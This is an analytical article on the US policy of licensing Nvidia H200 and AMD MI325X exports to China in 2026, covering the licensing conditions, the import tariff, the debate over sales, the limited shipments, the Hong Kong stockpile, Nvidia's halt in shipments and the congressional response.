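The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new policy on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under which BIS can still refuse a licence. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

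The H200 is well below both ceilings, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, only just qualifies. It has the same computing speed as the MI300X, so its TPP is 1,307 × 16 = 20,912. Its bandwidth is about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, joins the ceilings on TPP and bandwidth with "or", but a chip has to meet both. The difference could matter for the B30A, the half-size Blackwell chip that Trump had refused to let China have. Its bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second would be well within the limit, but its TPP of around 30,000 would be too high.

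To qualify for the new policy, an exporter has to certify several things and supply evidence for some of them:

- **Supply.** Exports must not delay any existing or new American order for the company's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments for use in the United States, counted from its launch to the date of the application. The introduction to the rule counts units and the legal text counts TPP, but for a single model the two give the same answer.
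- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there, although it may test a sample instead of every chip. It may have no financial stake in the transaction.
- **Customers.** The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons uses. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- **Remote access.** The exporter must list any cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power may not let prohibited users reach the chips or the algorithms trained on them, or pass the trained weights to undisclosed users without permission.

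The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, including shipments to China from other countries, and for sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. According to McGuire, this prevents those companies from using H200s to compete with American cloud providers elsewhere, but has the drawback of keeping all the chips they buy inside China.

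### How an import tariff collects the 25 per cent

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government instead charges a tariff when H200s enter the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and the rule requires testing on American soil, so Nvidia has to import them, pay the tariff, have a laboratory test them and then export them to China under a licence. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that the testing requirement may serve partly to get around the constitutional restriction.

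Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, a refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods, and that Nvidia might otherwise have used to recover the tariff. The tariff is 25 per cent of the chips' import value, so it will match the promised share of revenue only if that value is close to the price in China.

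White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* lists the two sets of technical ranges that trigger the tariff. The first is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and the second is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. These ranges closely fit the H200 and the MI325X and exclude other chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

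| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both ceilings | In a tariff range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| MI300X | 20,900 | 5,300 GB/s | Yes | No |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 35,900 | 8,000 GB/s | No | No |

Nothing in the rule prevents the government from licensing the H100, but CNAS assumes that it will license only the two chips on which it collects money.

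### The case for sales

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who can buy Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the money to improve their products. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse, so the American ban helped Beijing achieve this.

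Khan and colleagues reply that Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. Huawei could therefore sell its whole output even if Nvidia returned, and Beijing can guarantee it further orders through procurement rules. They cite a forecast that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, would increase production of processor dies for Huawei about 2.75-fold during 2026. ITIF's own point also weakens the case for sales, because a government determined to protect Huawei can keep the H200 out. Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that, by the day BIS issued its rule, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip.

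Sales would also earn money for Nvidia and the Treasury. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* warns that strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But its argument assumes that AI progress has reached a plateau, which progress in 2026 has contradicted. McGuire considers the gains modest and limited to a few chip companies, and argues that other American technology companies would face stronger Chinese competitors.

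ITIF also argued that the H200 is old, since Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips and preparing to release Rubin. Khan and colleagues answered that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. They estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50 per cent more money, part of which the Chinese government would probably subsidize.

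That estimate assumes training with 8-bit numbers. If developers move to 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper lacks, an H200 cluster would deliver only a fifth of the training performance per dollar of a Blackwell cluster, by Khan and colleagues' figures. They also expected Hopper chips to remain useful for training the most advanced models throughout 2026, and the H200 perhaps longer. Now that 2026 is almost over and Rubin is in mass production, the argument based on the H200's age is stronger than when ITIF made it.

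### The case against

Opponents point out that the H200 is better than anything China makes. According to Khan and colleagues, it has 32 per cent more computing power than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027, and its software was less reliable. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) also criticises the deal, but doubts that the H200, though an upgrade, would fundamentally change China's computing power. A buyer could make up a 32 per cent lead with a few more Huawei chips, if Huawei could supply them.

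The number of chips therefore matters more than the quality of each one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the same point, asking whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. Khan and colleagues estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales could reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit arithmetic.

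The January rule sets a high limit on H200 sales to China, at half the number sold to American customers. CNAS calculates the limit as 850,000 chips, starting from two million sold worldwide and assuming that 85 per cent went to American customers. McGuire takes two million as the American figure and arrives at one million. Both compare their totals with a Chinese output equivalent to roughly 400,000 H200s in 2026, which means that sales up to the limit would more than triple the new computing power available to China that year. CNAS warns that its estimate of Chinese production is very uncertain. It also concedes that America's lead would still widen if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed.

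Another objection is that H200s for China could displace better chips for American customers, because the H200 uses the same type of memory as Blackwell and similar packaging and manufacturing capacity. SK hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, according to CNAS, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand. BIS intends the supply certificate to prevent this displacement, but McGuire doubts that any exporter could credibly sign one during such shortages. However, Khan and colleagues think Nvidia has its own reason to favour Blackwell, which probably earns it more from each silicon wafer.

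The conditions on customers may be even harder to enforce. The most likely buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, and the US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services, so CNAS thinks it is unrealistic to expect these buyers to tell an American exporter about military users of their cloud services. BIS promises to check certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate", but McGuire argues that it has few ways to prove that a certificate is knowingly false.

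The smuggling case supports these doubts to some extent, because its participants got GPUs by lying about who would receive them. It also shows that investigators can catch such lies, at least while the goods are still in American warehouses. CNAS proposes that BIS require chips to verify their own location. This could reveal that an H200 had moved to a military site, but not that a military user was connecting to it over the internet. McGuire would return to refusing all exports of AI chips to China. He argues that the new conditions would block most sales anyway if enforced strictly, and would not address the risks that led to the controls if enforced loosely.

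## What happened to the licensed sales in 2026

The United States approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers of the H200 in 2026, but few of the chips reached mainland China. The Chinese government let in only small quantities, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

### Approval in Washington, resistance in Beijing

China resisted imports of the H200 from the start, as it had with the H20, and David Sacks was already complaining about it in January. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) attributes the resistance to a fear of greater dependence on American technology. China had some grounds for this fear, because the United States had repeatedly cut off chips that it had earlier allowed, and a company that built its data centres around the H200 could expect the same to happen again.

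Chinese technology companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips anyway. In May, Reuters reported that the US government had approved sales to ten of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. McGuire had predicted that the January conditions would block most sales if BIS enforced them strictly. BIS nevertheless approved sales to Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. Outsiders who haven't seen the application cannot tell whether Tencent's assurances were convincing or BIS applied the conditions loosely.

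On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments" had taken place under licences for the H200 and equivalent chips. He called the quantity "trivial" in an answer that covered both mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes him as describing "minimal exports". Neither report gives a number.

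Also in July, the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing was ready to make an exception. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference, they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

This division makes sense for a government trying to build its own chip industry. Inference gives Chinese manufacturers a large and steady market, while training is harder to move to their chips, partly because it relies on Nvidia's software. But the division leaves Chinese buyers with little use for the H200's faster memory, which helps mostly with inference.

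### The first deliveries

In mid-August, Reuters reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other Chinese companies might soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). These orders were small compared with what Washington had approved, which was up to 100,000 chips per company according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Ten such allowances would total a million chips, the same as McGuire's estimate of the most Nvidia could export under the January rule. Beijing's reported limit of 200,000 was a fifth of that.

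James also reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* names Hong Kong as the location and adds that the city cannot supply enough electricity to run the chips. The condition probably came from Beijing, since the American licences were for use in China. The companies could not easily send the chips elsewhere, because BIS still normally refuses licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the companies could at least store the chips there.

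### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. At 700 W each, that many GPUs would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers, which may explain why Hong Kong could store the chips but not use them.

Some H200s had reached China. One person told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of them in the previous few months. Three people said that small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

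One source said that by the end of October dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000, or $115,000 per GPU) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China.

Memory costs alone can't easily explain a threefold rise, which suggests that Chinese buyers still badly wanted the H200 and that Beijing's import limits were keeping the price up. But the figures are asking prices in an unofficial market, from a single source, and they don't show how many servers people bought at those prices.

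### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave the first substantial sales figure on 17 November, telling investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She then said, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

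The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 per cent of $89 billion in the previous quarter, which ended on 26 July. Licensed sales over the two quarters therefore totalled less than $3.3 billion.

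Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China. That alone would have been weak evidence that sales had ended, because Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre computing revenue out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion worth of these products. The explicit statement that shipments had stopped, however, was new.

Kress was acting chief executive at the time, because Nvidia had announced Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Huang had lobbied for the licences for months, and he resigned amid scrutiny of his relationship with the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Kress did not say when shipments had stopped, and they may have stopped before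 Huang left, so it is unclear whether his departure was connected with the halt.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Harvey Jones, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This does not explain the halt either. The simplest explanation is that Beijing was not admitting the chips already in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more. Huang returned as chief executive later in November, but by early December there was still no report that shipments had resumed.

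### Whether the revenue fits the stockpile

Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion is much too small to account for 600,000 H200s, since it would mean a price of $4,000 per chip. A year earlier, by Reuters' figures, an eight-GPU server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or some $38,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server and the dealer's profit. Nvidia has not published its price to Chinese customers, so the table uses three possible prices.

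| Assumed price per H200 | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | $12 billion |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | $18 billion |
| $40,000 | 60,000 | $24 billion |

The revenue fits the reported deliveries much better. If five to ten companies received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. The number of H200s behind the $2.4 billion could be lower, because "licensed Hopper products" may include some H20s.

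The timing is also hard to explain. If Kessler was right that exports to the mainland and Hong Kong were still trivial in mid-July, almost all of the 600,000 chips must have arrived in less than four months, at roughly 160,000 a month. That is more than twice the about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month that Nvidia was shipping at the start of December. Nvidia could have supplied chips that fast only by building up a large stock in advance.

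Both figures could still be correct if they describe different chips. Nvidia records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, so it may still have owned most of the stock in Hong Kong. Some of the chips could also have come through other sellers, outside the licences. Or the two sources could have confused chips ordered with chips delivered. Nvidia cannot have sold 600,000 H200s under the licences for $2.4 billion. Kress's figure is more reliable for completed sales because it comes from the company's accounts.

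### The predictions about sales

Supporters of the licences had predicted that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. The events of 2026 hardly tested this, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. But Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia hardware. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter.

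Those orders make James's conclusion that Chinese chips had cornered the market look exaggerated. They also weaken the case for licensing the H200. The cards run Nvidia's software too, so Chinese developers could apparently stay within Nvidia's system without the more powerful chip.

Khan and colleagues had replied to the supporters that Beijing could protect Huawei's sales whatever Washington did. This has been the most accurate prediction so far, since Beijing limited imports and reserved inference for Chinese processors as far as it could. It remains unknown whether Huawei would have lost many sales if Beijing had let the H200 in freely. The high prices suggest that Chinese manufacturers were not meeting demand, in which case Huawei might still have sold everything it could make.

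The licensed sales brought in little money by Nvidia's standards. If the chips' import value equalled the full $2.4 billion, the 25 per cent tariff would have brought the US Treasury $600 million. Sales up to the January rule's limit would have earned many times more, so the small sum reflects Beijing's decision as much as the value of the market.

Opponents had warned that the licences could more than triple the new computing power available to China in 2026, but that has not happened. CNAS and McGuire had expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H200s that year, so 50,000 to 100,000 imported ones would add an eighth to a quarter to that output. American safeguards had little to do with this result. If the reported stock in Hong Kong is real, Beijing could add another 600,000 chips, one and a half times the expected domestic output, just by letting them in.

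Whether Nvidia already had the H200s in stock also matters to the warning that exports would use up scarce parts and factory capacity. At six stacks per chip, 600,000 H200s contain 3.6 million stacks of HBM3e, enough for 450,000 B200s, which use eight each. Nvidia was short of supplies in 2026, and Huang said in August that without constraints its growth "would be a lot higher", as Stan reported. H200s made that year may well have displaced better chips for other customers, while any already in stock displaced little. The year's public figures are not enough to tell whether the chips were newly made or came from stock.

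### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on foreign data centres. Export controls on physical goods did not clearly cover this. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China also needed licences for advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), but these companies could still rent chips owned by others.

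In mid-November the government moved to restrict such arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as intended to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

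Under the rule, foreign data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because the government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Sellers with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

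The rule took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment. It does not change the January policy on direct H200 sales. But if BIS can enforce the rule, Chinese developers will find it harder to train models abroad and will have more reason to press Beijing to allow H200 imports. Beijing could also take the rule as further evidence that relying on American chips is risky.

### The bills and the December hearing

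Many members of Congress wanted stricter controls. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. In the Senate, according to ABC News, one proposal would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips sold to China, which could give it a say over future H200 sales. Another would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which would make it harder for China to produce substitutes for the H200.

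Senators also want the Commerce Department to track chips after export. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location, much as CNAS proposed for the H200. In mid-November ABC News still described the Senate measures as proposals.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, mostly about smuggling and Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

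His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), repeats part of the argument for sales, that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. It also says the United States should have first access to the most advanced chips, and access to more of them than any other country. It does not mention the H200 or ask for sales to resume. Huang described new compliance measures, including a board committee on export controls and a technology called Fleet Intelligence for detecting smuggling, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

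Senators from both parties were hostile. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and of lying to justify sales to China.

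Opponents of the licences had warned that the government could not keep the chips from military users or stop buyers from lying. The indirect shipments that Reuters reported, and the Blackwell servers on sale in China, show that chips still get around the controls, but not that a licensed buyer broke its promises. So few licensed H200s reached the mainland that the conditions on their use have barely been tested.

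The committee also wanted to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences. It authorised a subpoena in case he failed to appear on 17 December, though Lutnick had written that day that he would attend.
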